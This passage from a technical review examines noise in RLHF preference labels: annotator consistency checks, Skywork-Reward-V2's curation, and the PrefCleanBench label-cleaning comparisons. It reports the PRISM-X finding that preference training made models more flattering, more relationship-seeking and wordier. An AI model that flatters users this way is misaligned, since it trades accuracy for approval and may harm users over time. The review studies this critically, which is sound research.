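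The remedies differ. The team would drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people improvise, and fix the task where people misunderstand it.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that people aren't firmly committed to their choices between AI responses. Fifty participants compared responses and explained their choices. For each participant, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the selected one four times. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants saw both responses when choosing but only one when explaining, so they may simply have forgotten. Some explanations also fit the original choice better than the swapped one.

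### Four checks and one score

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of consistency:

| Check | What the annotator sees | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item in a later session | No opinion |
| Across wordings | The same request in different words | A preference made up on the spot |
| Across orders | The same two responses in reverse order | Little effort, or undue influence from the first response |
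| Across related items | Different items about the same value | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

For each of the first three, an annotator's score is the share of items on which both answers match. With ratings from 0 to 100, two answers can count as matching if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. The fourth score is the correlation between the annotator's answers to related items.

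The score expected from random answers depends on the check. Someone who picks between two responses at random scores about 0.5 on the first three checks and about 0 on the fourth. Someone who gives random ratings from 0 to 100 gives two ratings within 15 points of each other only 28% of the time. A cutoff that suits choices would therefore be wrong for ratings.

The team suggests three ways to combine the checks into one reliability score. Suppose an annotator scores 0.9 over time, 0.6 across wordings, 0.95 across orders and 0.7 across related items. An equally weighted average gives 0.79, while taking the lowest score gives 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.7 would accept the annotator only if the scores are averaged. The third option is to apply the checks in sequence, starting with repeats and then rewordings, which would also show which check the annotator fails. A developer could use the result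 to weight each annotator's labels in training. The developer could also use the same data to score each item by the share of annotators who answer it the same way twice.

For routine work, the team recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. Twenty repeats can reveal that someone answers at random, but little else, because the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for a person whose true rate of matching answers is 80%.

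All of this is a proposal. The team didn't calculate the combined score for any annotator, because no dataset it used allows all four checks.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

The team analyzed two datasets, testing only ratings in both, not choices between two responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated AI responses on a slider that stored a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, without seeing any responses. PRISM contains some repeated items, which the team used to check consistency over time. PluriHarms has no repeats, so the team used its similar prompts to check consistency across wordings. The team didn't test the effect of order in either dataset.

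In PRISM, the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases, or 136 pairs. The prompt, the response and the model were all identical in 44 of these. The team sorted the 44 by probable cause:

- 25 were non-attitudes. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- 14 were preferences made up on the spot.
- 4 were misunderstandings, such as a high rating for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
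- 1 was a real but unsettled opinion.

These counts can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team only looked at ratings that had changed. The team classed all 18 changes on greetings and similar content as non-attitudes, but this is nearly true by definition, because they used that label mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the ratings.

Some of the changes may have causes other than annotator inconsistency. PRISM participants saw up to four responses at once in the opening turn, so they could give the same greeting 100 next to poor replies and 50 next to better ones. In later turns, participants rated two replies sampled from the same model (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). If the two were identical, the filter would count them as a repeat, even though the person saw both on the same screen.

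A changed rating also doesn't necessarily change a preference label. One person rated a neutral reply about Kanye West 87 one time and 54 another, but may have preferred it to the alternative both times.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

To check consistency across wordings, the team found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent. On these three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems.

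The prompts may not be equivalent. One reactor prompt is about raising reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first got an average rating of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so many people apparently thought one was more dangerous than the other. In another pair, one prompt is about which degrees Goldman Sachs executives commonly hold, and the other is about where its CEO went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and independent validation would help, according to the paper.

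The check also lacks a baseline. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app had almost the same average rating (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. The wording didn't shift ratings in a common direction, so many of these people might have changed their ratings just as much if they had seen the same prompt twice. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts that could test this.

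Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain the results, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest rated unambiguous prompts sensibly. This rules out people who never read the prompts, but not lapses in attention on long technical ones.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. But the team didn't select these annotators with repeated or reworded questions. Instead, it had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, it computed

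$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of their ratings of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The team interprets this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A careful annotator can easily get a high ratio. Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm that range from mild to severe, and that the expected variance for a random set is 900 for both. The first considers the whole subject dangerous and gives 95, 90, 100, 95 and 90, for a ratio of 0.02. The second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 0.89. The second person counts as far less consistent, despite having distinguished mild prompts from severe ones as the task required. This is a serious problem in PluriHarms, which includes prompts at many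 levels of harm by design.

The team split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher on a 100-point scale. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, or half that gap, though the full gap is sometimes mistaken for the effect of filtering.

To measure flipped judgments, the team repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure is 18.6%, but 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The published figure may combine both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or the team may have used fewer than 150 prompts.

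The team didn't report what happens when the same number of annotators is removed at random, which would also flip some verdicts. Suppose the share of annotators who call a prompt harmful is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 prompts. Removing a random half of 100 annotators would then flip about 6 verdicts. If twice as many prompts were close to an even split, the same removal would flip about 12. PluriHarms has many borderline prompts by design, so chance could account for a good part of the 17 flipped verdicts.

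Chance can't explain the 13-point gap. The team concludes that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. It is at least as plausible that the ratio makes permissive annotators look inconsistent, because strict ones rate nearly everything in a dangerous theme close to 100 and so have little variance there. If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove a viewpoint rather than noise. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so that viewpoint doesn't belong to any obvious demographic group. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

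### Biases that annotators and reward models share

Consistency checks and reward scores both miss a bias that most annotators hold firmly. PRISM-X is a recent example. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train two models on PRISM preferences, one on everyone's pooled choices and one that also adapted to each person. Two years after participants had given those preferences, the researchers invited 530 of them back to talk with these and other models without knowing which was which. People preferred both trained models to the original one. But training had also made the models more flattering, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier, even though the models that wrote the PRISM responses had been instructed to stay under 50 words.

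A reward model trained on labels that favor flattery would presumably learn the same preference. It would give a high margin to a label that favors a flattering reply and a low or negative margin to one that favors a blunter, more accurate reply. The labels it flags would therefore include correct ones, as happens with any mistake that most annotators make. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because an annotator who prefers flattery will probably choose the flattering reply again.

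These labels are reliable in the sense that they accurately record what people liked in a short conversation, and other people would often give the same ones. They could still be mistakes if "reliable" also means reflecting what is good for users over time. Kirk and colleagues worry that such behavior could harm users in the long term, and no rating at the end of a conversation can measure that.

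A reward model can also give higher scores for a trait that its labels don't support. In the label-swapping experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. So if many labels don't reflect an opinion, scores may still rise with length, which would make annotators who happen to favor longer responses look more reliable.

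### Comparing consistency with reward margins

Annotators with stable but unusual preferences pass the consistency checks, but their labels get poor reward scores. The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* explains that more data of the usual kind doesn't help, because pooled labels can't distinguish firm disagreement between groups from a mild preference that everyone shares. A reward model can therefore have a low training loss and still be wrong about what each group wants.

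No study seems to have compared reward scores with consistency for the same annotators, so it is unclear how often people with poor reward scores are also inconsistent. The closest is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants compared a response written with access to personal information about them with one written without it. In its repeat test, participants kept 73.9% of their strong preferences. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, matched only 58.8% of participants' strong preferences without access to the personal information and 52.9% with it. Always picking the response written without personal information would have matched 55.0%.

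Participants' inconsistency can't fully explain this poor result. If people pick their usual favorite with the same probability each time, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that this probability is about 85%, so a perfect model would match about 85% of the labels. This estimate is rough because there were only 46 repeated strong preferences. Much of the conflict probably came from the reward model. When given the personal information, it scored the personalized response higher in 81.1% of comparisons, while participants preferred that response in 45.0%. Anyone who consistently disliked unnecessary personal touches would therefore have looked unreliable when judged by the model's scores.

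The study doesn't report either measure for individual participants, and existing datasets are unlikely to allow it. PRISM links every rating to an anonymous ID, and Verhoeven and colleagues have trained reward models on it. But the percentages Ghafouri and colleagues report imply only about 680 near-repeats from about 390 people, an average of fewer than two each. A new collection with 20 repeats per person and a few hundred annotators could show whether inconsistent people also tend to get low margins, though 20 repeats would be too few to judge any individual.

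## Human checking guided by reward models in Skywork-Reward-V2

A developer with millions of comparisons can check only a small share of them by hand, and reward scores can help choose which ones. In *RLTHF*, a language model labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels and sort the comparisons by margin. They keep labels with high margins and flip those with very negative margins, both without human review. For example, if labels count as safe above a margin of 3, the researchers flip those below −3. People then start relabeling at −3, where mistakes are common but flipping every label would be too risky.

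The paper reports that this method matches fully human-labeled data with 6–7% of the human work. But its ground truth was human labels that a reward model had already corrected, which made them unusually easy for a reward model to predict.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Skywork used reward scores on a much larger scale. They gathered a pool of 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Language models had written the prompt or the responses in over 99% of the pool.

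### Stage 1: learning from the reward model's mistakes

Skywork-Reward-V2 started with 80,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each one, language models wrote a short description of the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a good response should contain and how to judge that pair. Human verifiers used this description, correcting it where necessary, to choose the better response.

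Verifiers could consult search engines and leading chatbots, but they weren't allowed to leave the decision to a model. They had to search the web to check facts, and they used a language model to run any code. For many objective questions, language models had marked each response as correct or incorrect before the verifier saw it. Verifiers did objective, uncontroversial comparisons first and discarded any they couldn't decide.

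The team calls the human-verified comparisons gold and those labeled by language models silver. It then went through eight rounds of three steps:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver labels, and keep the version that best predicts the gold labels.
2. Find the gold comparisons that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and fetch similar comparisons from the unchecked pool.
3. Have several language models label the fetched comparisons, after showing them up to eight similar gold examples. Each model answers repeatedly, and the team combines the answers into one silver label.

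If the reward model gives a gold label the probability p, the number of similar comparisons to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gold label with a probability of 0.3 brings in eight new comparisons, one with 0.6 brings in four and one with 0.95 brings in one. So when the reward model contradicts a label in this stage, the team assumes that the model is wrong and gets it more data of that kind.

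### Stage 2: filtering by agreement

In Stage 2, the team instead treated a conflict as a reason to doubt the label. It trained a second reward model, the gold model, only on human-verified comparisons. It then kept a comparison if the original label matched the rankings of both the gold model and either the best Stage 1 model or the language models. To save money, the team used the language models only on comparisons where the Stage 1 model contradicted the label. About 5 million comparisons passed without any new labeling.

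Like a vote, the rule ignores the size of the margin.

No people took part in Stage 2, and its pool contained no data originally labeled by people, because the team had put all such data in Stage 1.

| Part of the data | Number of comparisons | Who or what decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Under 500,000 | People, with search engines and language models as aids |
| Silver | Most of the rest of Stage 1's roughly 1 million | Language models, guided by gold examples |
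| Kept in Stage 2 | About 25 million | An automatic source, confirmed by reward models and sometimes language models |
| Discarded | About 14 million | The original source; the team reversed labels from this part for one experimental model |

The number of gold comparisons is probably much closer to 100,000 than to 500,000. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or about 78,000 to 117,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the 26 million comparisons in the final set.

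### Curated and uncurated data

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the Stage 1 data to measure what the curation contributed. The table shows the models' average scores on reward model benchmarks.

| Training data | Seed data | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Kept comparisons | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Kept comparisons, plus discarded ones with reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
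| Comparisons kept without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus discarded ones with reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

More data barely helped without curation. Adding another 12 million uncurated comparisons in Stage 2 didn't raise the score above the initial model's. The smaller set of comparisons kept after curation gave a much better result, so data size can't explain that gain.

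Reversing the discarded labels added another four points by round 8. This step also added data, so the gain combines the effects of corrected labels and a larger dataset. The first and third rows give a fairer test because they contain roughly the same comparisons, but with many labels reversed. Their scores differ by 10.8 points, which is strong evidence that the original labels were often wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

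Human guidance accounts for a large part of the improvement. The paper reports that it adds 8–9 points, but that figure includes the reversed labels. Among kept comparisons alone, the gap between the runs with and without guidance is 4.8 points. This may understate the effect of guidance, because the run without it used comparisons that the team had fetched using gold labels.

Without human guidance, reversing the discarded labels gained only 0.3 points, well within the variation between rounds. A possible explanation comes from a separate check, in which the team asked people to choose the better response in a sample of comparisons that different filters would keep or flip.

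| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best Stage 1 model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

When one of the older public models contradicted a label, people agreed with the model only slightly more than half the time, and combining the two older models didn't help. When the gold model and the Stage 1 model were combined, people agreed with them 92% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that reward scores can identify wrong labels, but it applies to reward models trained on careful labels for the same kind of data.

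The check has weaknesses. The paper doesn't give the sample size, and the people who checked the labels were probably following the same instructions as those who had trained the gold model. If the rates held for all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded comparisons, people would reject about 41% of the original labels. That is very high even for machine labels, so the sample may not represent the whole pool. The team also says it hasn't thoroughly verified the reversed labels and that some discarded comparisons were fine.

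### People with and without aids

Other experiments compared human and automatic curation within a single round, because each round builds on the last and annotation takes too long to repeat the whole process. Filtering by language models alone raised the benchmark score by 0.1 points. Showing those models similar gold examples added 0.9 points, and filtering by people raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's.

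The human advantage depends heavily on the aids. In a further test, the same annotators curated three different subsets of the data:

| What the annotators had | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No curation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also the descriptions written by language models | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

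Before curation, models trained on the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people could easily be chance. Neither people nor language models achieved much on their own. "Human annotation" in this project therefore means a person checking evidence that a model often helped to find.

Agreement with the gold labels followed a similar pattern. People without language model tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, and language models with retrieved gold examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison favors the last method because its examples came from the same gold set as the labels it had to predict. The 81% figure also suggests that a careful person's label can change once they have looked things up.

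The experiments don't isolate the effect of the agreement rule. No run replaced only the rule while keeping the human labels, and none applied the same amount of human effort to randomly chosen comparisons. The experiments also don't compare the rule with other ways of cleaning labels.

The benchmarks may also favor this kind of curation. Verifiers started with objective questions and dropped those they couldn't decide, and the authors note that benchmark comparisons also tend to have a clear winner. Some of the gain may come from leaving out close or subjective comparisons rather than correcting mistakes. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that 4,957 comparisons that overlapped with RewardBench had already been removed from the seed dataset, and the Skywork team removed further overlaps with all its benchmarks.

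The best final model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. The experimental version with reversed labels reached 88.6. Ordinary users' choices were harder to predict. A public sister model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on the same benchmarks but matched only 57.3% of LM Arena users' choices on coding.

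### A smaller version in Chinese

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler form of the same idea to build CheemsPreference, a Chinese-language dataset. Annotators ranked responses to 3,260 prompts, which gave 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o labeled another 332,370, but its preferences were sometimes circular (A over B, B over C and C over A). A reward model trained on the human labels then filtered GPT-4o's labels until each prompt had a consistent ranking.

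The researchers trained a reward model on each version of the data and tested each model on the English RewardBench and their own human-labeled Chinese benchmark.

| Training data | Accuracy on real Chinese user requests | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o labels | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by the reward model | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Human labels and fully processed GPT-4o labels | 83.2% | 91.9% |

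Filtering closed nearly the whole gap in Chinese, but the filtered labels were still no better than the human ones, even though there were about nine times as many before filtering. We would expect this if the new model mainly learned to imitate the reward model that did the filtering. The human labels also had an advantage on the Chinese benchmark because annotators had followed the same procedure for the labels and the benchmark. On RewardBench, the filtered labels did slightly better, perhaps because they covered more kinds of prompts.

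### When a model selects its successor's data

Both projects use one reward model to select the training data for the next, which can reinforce the first model's mistakes. If most labels for a type of question favor the wrong response, for instance because it sounds more confident, a reward model trained on them learns the mistake. Filtering the same data with that model will then keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones. Reversing the discarded labels would make every label for those questions wrong, and the next model would learn the mistake more strongly.

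*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to absorb systematic errors of this kind, and that more data doesn't reliably prevent models from amplifying them. However, repeated training doesn't always make a bias grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the traits of language models trained repeatedly on their own output mostly stayed the same or faded. DPO could amplify traits, but this effect disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The paper still warns that repeated updates on user feedback could easily amplify a trait that the feedback consistently rewards. These experiments concern models that generate text, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models that select labels.

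The gold set is Skywork's main protection against such a loop. If it contains questions where the confident response is wrong, the reward model will give the human labels for those questions low probabilities. The method will then retrieve similar comparisons, and the language models will see the human labels before labeling the new comparisons. In Stage 2, the gold model provides a check that doesn't depend on the silver labels.

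This only works for mistakes that the gold set covers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters favored personalized responses far more often than people did. Comparisons involving personalized responses were probably rare in its training data. Without the personal information in its input, the model picked the personalized response in only 19.6% of comparisons, so the information itself seems to have swayed its scores.

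Models can also influence the gold labels, since language models wrote the guidelines that verifiers followed. In a check of 500 descriptions, people accepted the models' judgment of whether a question was objective 87.4% of the time and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. A guideline that wrongly asks for more detail could make verifiers choose the longer response, and the gold model and language model judges would probably miss the mistake.

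Verifiers also had to apply the guideline even if they preferred the other response. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. The gold model extends the effect of this rule to Stage 2, where it can discard a label that reflects an unusual taste without human review.

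## Whether cleaning labels by reward scores produces better-trained models

Developers clean preference labels hoping to train a better assistant. Skywork's cleaned data did produce better reward models, but the cleaning took months of human checking. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Samuel Yeh and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison test fully automatic cleaning. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets by training a language model on each cleaned version.

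### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

The methods belong to four families:

- A language model judge: GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher.
- Reward margins: eight models trained on the dataset score its comparisons, and the labels with the lowest average margins count as wrong.
- A committee vote: six public reward models vote on each label. In one version a label counts as wrong if all six oppose it, and in another if at least four do.
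- Rules about prompts and text: two of these keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for their complexity or variety. The others measure how much a prompt helps a language model predict the responses.

Five of the detection rules come in two versions, one that removes suspect comparisons and one that flips their labels. The other three only remove suspect comparisons.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They used GPT-4o to compare the model's responses on 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, which gives a win-or-tie rate. They also scored the responses with URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average score, with the win-or-tie rate in brackets.

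| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label, removed | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| Lowest margins, removed | 6.33 (68.0%) | 3.89 (68.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Whole committee opposes, removed | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63.0%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52.0%) |
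| Committee majority opposes, removed | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Committee majority opposes, flipped | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Only complex prompts kept | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |

Removing the comparisons that a majority of the committee opposed gave the highest average score of all 13 methods on all four datasets. The gain was large on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and small on the other two.

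On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models opposed lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every label that a majority opposed, including those same labels, raised it to 8.48. Label quality doesn't easily explain this difference. Scores may simply vary a lot between training runs, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

Cleaning with GPT-4o gave disappointing results, even though the same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, later judged the trained models. Yeh and Li read some of the HH-RLHF comparisons on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually similar in quality. They suggest that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o picks almost at random and keeps about half of the pairs, whereas the committee's votes are mixed and it is more likely to remove the pair. But under the majority rule, the committee removes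 a pair only if at least four of its six models oppose the label. If the models voted at random, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer such pairs than GPT-4o.

### Removing or flipping

Removing flagged labels gave a higher average score than flipping them in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 12,000 of them along with 8,000 correct ones. Removing the flagged labels leaves 80,000, of which 90% are correct. Flipping them corrects 12,000 labels but makes 8,000 correct ones wrong, so 84% of the full dataset is correct. Flipping would leave a cleaner dataset only if the share of flagged labels that were wrong exceeded the share of unflagged labels that were correct, which is 90% here.

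Ordinary reward models are far less accurate than that. When Liu and colleagues had people check the label flips made by older Skywork models, they agreed with at most 61% of them. Agreement exceeded 90% only for Skywork's final filter, which relied on careful human labels.

Flipping also can't repair a comparison in which both responses are bad. In PrefCleanBench, a wrong flip trains the model first to imitate the worse response and then to prefer it.

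Two other studies found little benefit from flipping labels. In one, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) flipped the UltraFeedback labels that disagreed with a public reward model's scores. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for a Llama model.

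Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare removing comparisons from HH-RLHF with flipping their labels. They measured how much the probability of each label changed after Qwen saw a similar comparison with its label, instead of using a reward model. They flagged the 8,500 comparisons with the most unusual changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each one against the similar comparison that conflicted with it most, and identified 3,873 faulty comparisons.

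The model matched 68.45% of the test labels after DPO training on the original data. Removing the faulty comparisons gave 68.76%. Flipping most of them and removing those with two bad responses gave 68.55% in one run and 68.96% in another. These two runs differ by almost as much as the better one gained over the original data, so neither treatment has a clear advantage. Cleaning affected only 2.4% of the dataset, so any effect was bound to be small.

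### Other algorithms and base models

Yeh and Li repeated their tests with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, using the committee majority and the complex-prompt rule. The table shows how often each raised the average score.

| Tests | Committee majority, removed | Only complex prompts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seven other algorithms, four datasets each | 26 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
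| Four other base models, four datasets each | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Among the algorithms, the committee failed in two cases, both with alternatives to DPO. The score fell from 6.92 to 4.31 with CPO on HelpSteer2, and from 3.83 to 3.37 with KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o's win-or-tie rates in these cases were 70.5% and 63.5%, which on their own would have looked like successes.

With other base models, committee cleaning raised the score in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and one of those three gains was just 0.004 points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF both contain many harmful requests. On such prompts, a committee may be correcting mistakes, removing pairs of bad responses or applying a different standard for when to refuse, and the scores don't show which of these effects occurred.

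### Whether a better model means better detection

A method can improve a model without finding any wrong labels. The complex-prompt rule ignores the labels, yet it raised the DPO score on three datasets and had a slightly higher win-or-tie rate than the committee on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. With the seven other algorithms, it gave a higher average score than the committee in 12 of 28 tests. These results are a good reason to doubt that the committee is the best detector of wrong labels just because its data trained the best models.

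The committee may have worked partly by removing poor prompts. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons where a majority of the committee contradicted the label and 50 where it didn't. Many of the contradicted comparisons had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and some of their labels were correct. Consistent with this, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that reward scores contradicted 20–30% of the labels in popular datasets, and that the margins between scores were strongly correlated with prompt quality.

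In the experiment by Song and colleagues, more accurate error detection also did not visibly improve the trained model. In one run they skipped Gemini's check and removed nearly all of the 8,500 flagged comparisons, although Gemini had cleared more than half of them. The trained model matched 68.79% of test labels, about the same as after removing only the confirmed errors.

The planted-flip test by Luo and colleagues is an even clearer case. RW-DPO missed about 70% of the flipped labels, yet a Skywork reward model more often gave higher scores to the RW-DPO model's responses than to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The win rate rose from 53.4% with 10% of labels flipped to 55.1% with 30% flipped, while accuracy on clean preference labels fell slightly.

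#### Conflicts between the two outcomes

The two outcome measures in PrefCleanBench, win-or-tie rate and average score, often conflict. On UltraFeedback, removing the labels with the lowest margins gave a win-or-tie rate of 68%, but the average score fell from 4.11 to 3.89. Across all 52 combinations of method and dataset, the win-or-tie rate was above 50% in 45, while the average score rose in only 22. Much of this difference arises because the win-or-tie rate counts ties as successes. With 200 prompts, a rate near 65% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

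Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgments on 50 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They describe the agreement as high but don't give a figure. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge but doesn't solve the problem with ties.

The average score has a different weakness, as in the earlier committee study, because the reward model that produces it may share the committee's preferences. The results are consistent with some overlap. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored the committee's version well above the complex-prompt version (7.29 to 6.72), whereas GPT-4o's win-or-tie rates slightly favored complex prompts.

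The paper repeats the scoring with two more reward models. The committee's gains on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 hold under both. On UltraFeedback, however, one of them, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, scored the model trained on the original data above every model trained on data from the 13 cleaning methods. The committee included a larger QRM model from the same developer, and that overlap should, if anything, have favored the committee's data.

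#### Choosing the share to remove

The margin method had a further advantage, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best result. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. The best is 0.33 above the original data's score, but the average of the four is only 0.12 above it. The scores also don't follow the smooth pattern one would expect if the method removed wrong labels first and then good ones.

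The criterion for the best share of labels to remove was also inconsistent across datasets. For UltraFeedback the paper reports the share with the highest win-or-tie rate, even though the average score was below the original at every share. For PKU-SafeRLHF it reports the share with the highest average score, although another share had a higher win-or-tie rate. The paper notes that the best shares lie between 20% and 30%, close to the known amount of noise in HH-RLHF. That noise figure comes from counting negative margins, so the match is weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

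Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels, they can't count how many good labels a method removes or how many wrong ones it misses. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. Deliberately flipped labels, like those in *PLC-DPO* and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, provide known errors, but only artificial ones.

### Random removal as a control

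PrefCleanBench does not test removing comparisons at random. This matters because cleaning also changes how long a model trains. At the paper's settings, one pass of DPO through all of HH-RLHF takes about 2,500 steps, while one pass through 6,000 comparisons takes 94. A model might do better only because it trained less on HH-RLHF's old and often poor responses.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) included this control in *Less is More*. They used DPO to train a small Llama model on sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen either at random or by margin. The margins came from either a public Skywork reward model or a small model they had trained with DPO on 2,000 comparisons from the same dataset. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

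| Training data | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest Skywork margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Skywork margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative Skywork margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest DPO margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| DPO margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative DPO margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
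| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

In the first column, the random control of 2,000 summaries scored almost ten points higher than the full dataset, so a cleaning method could have appeared to work there just by shrinking the data.

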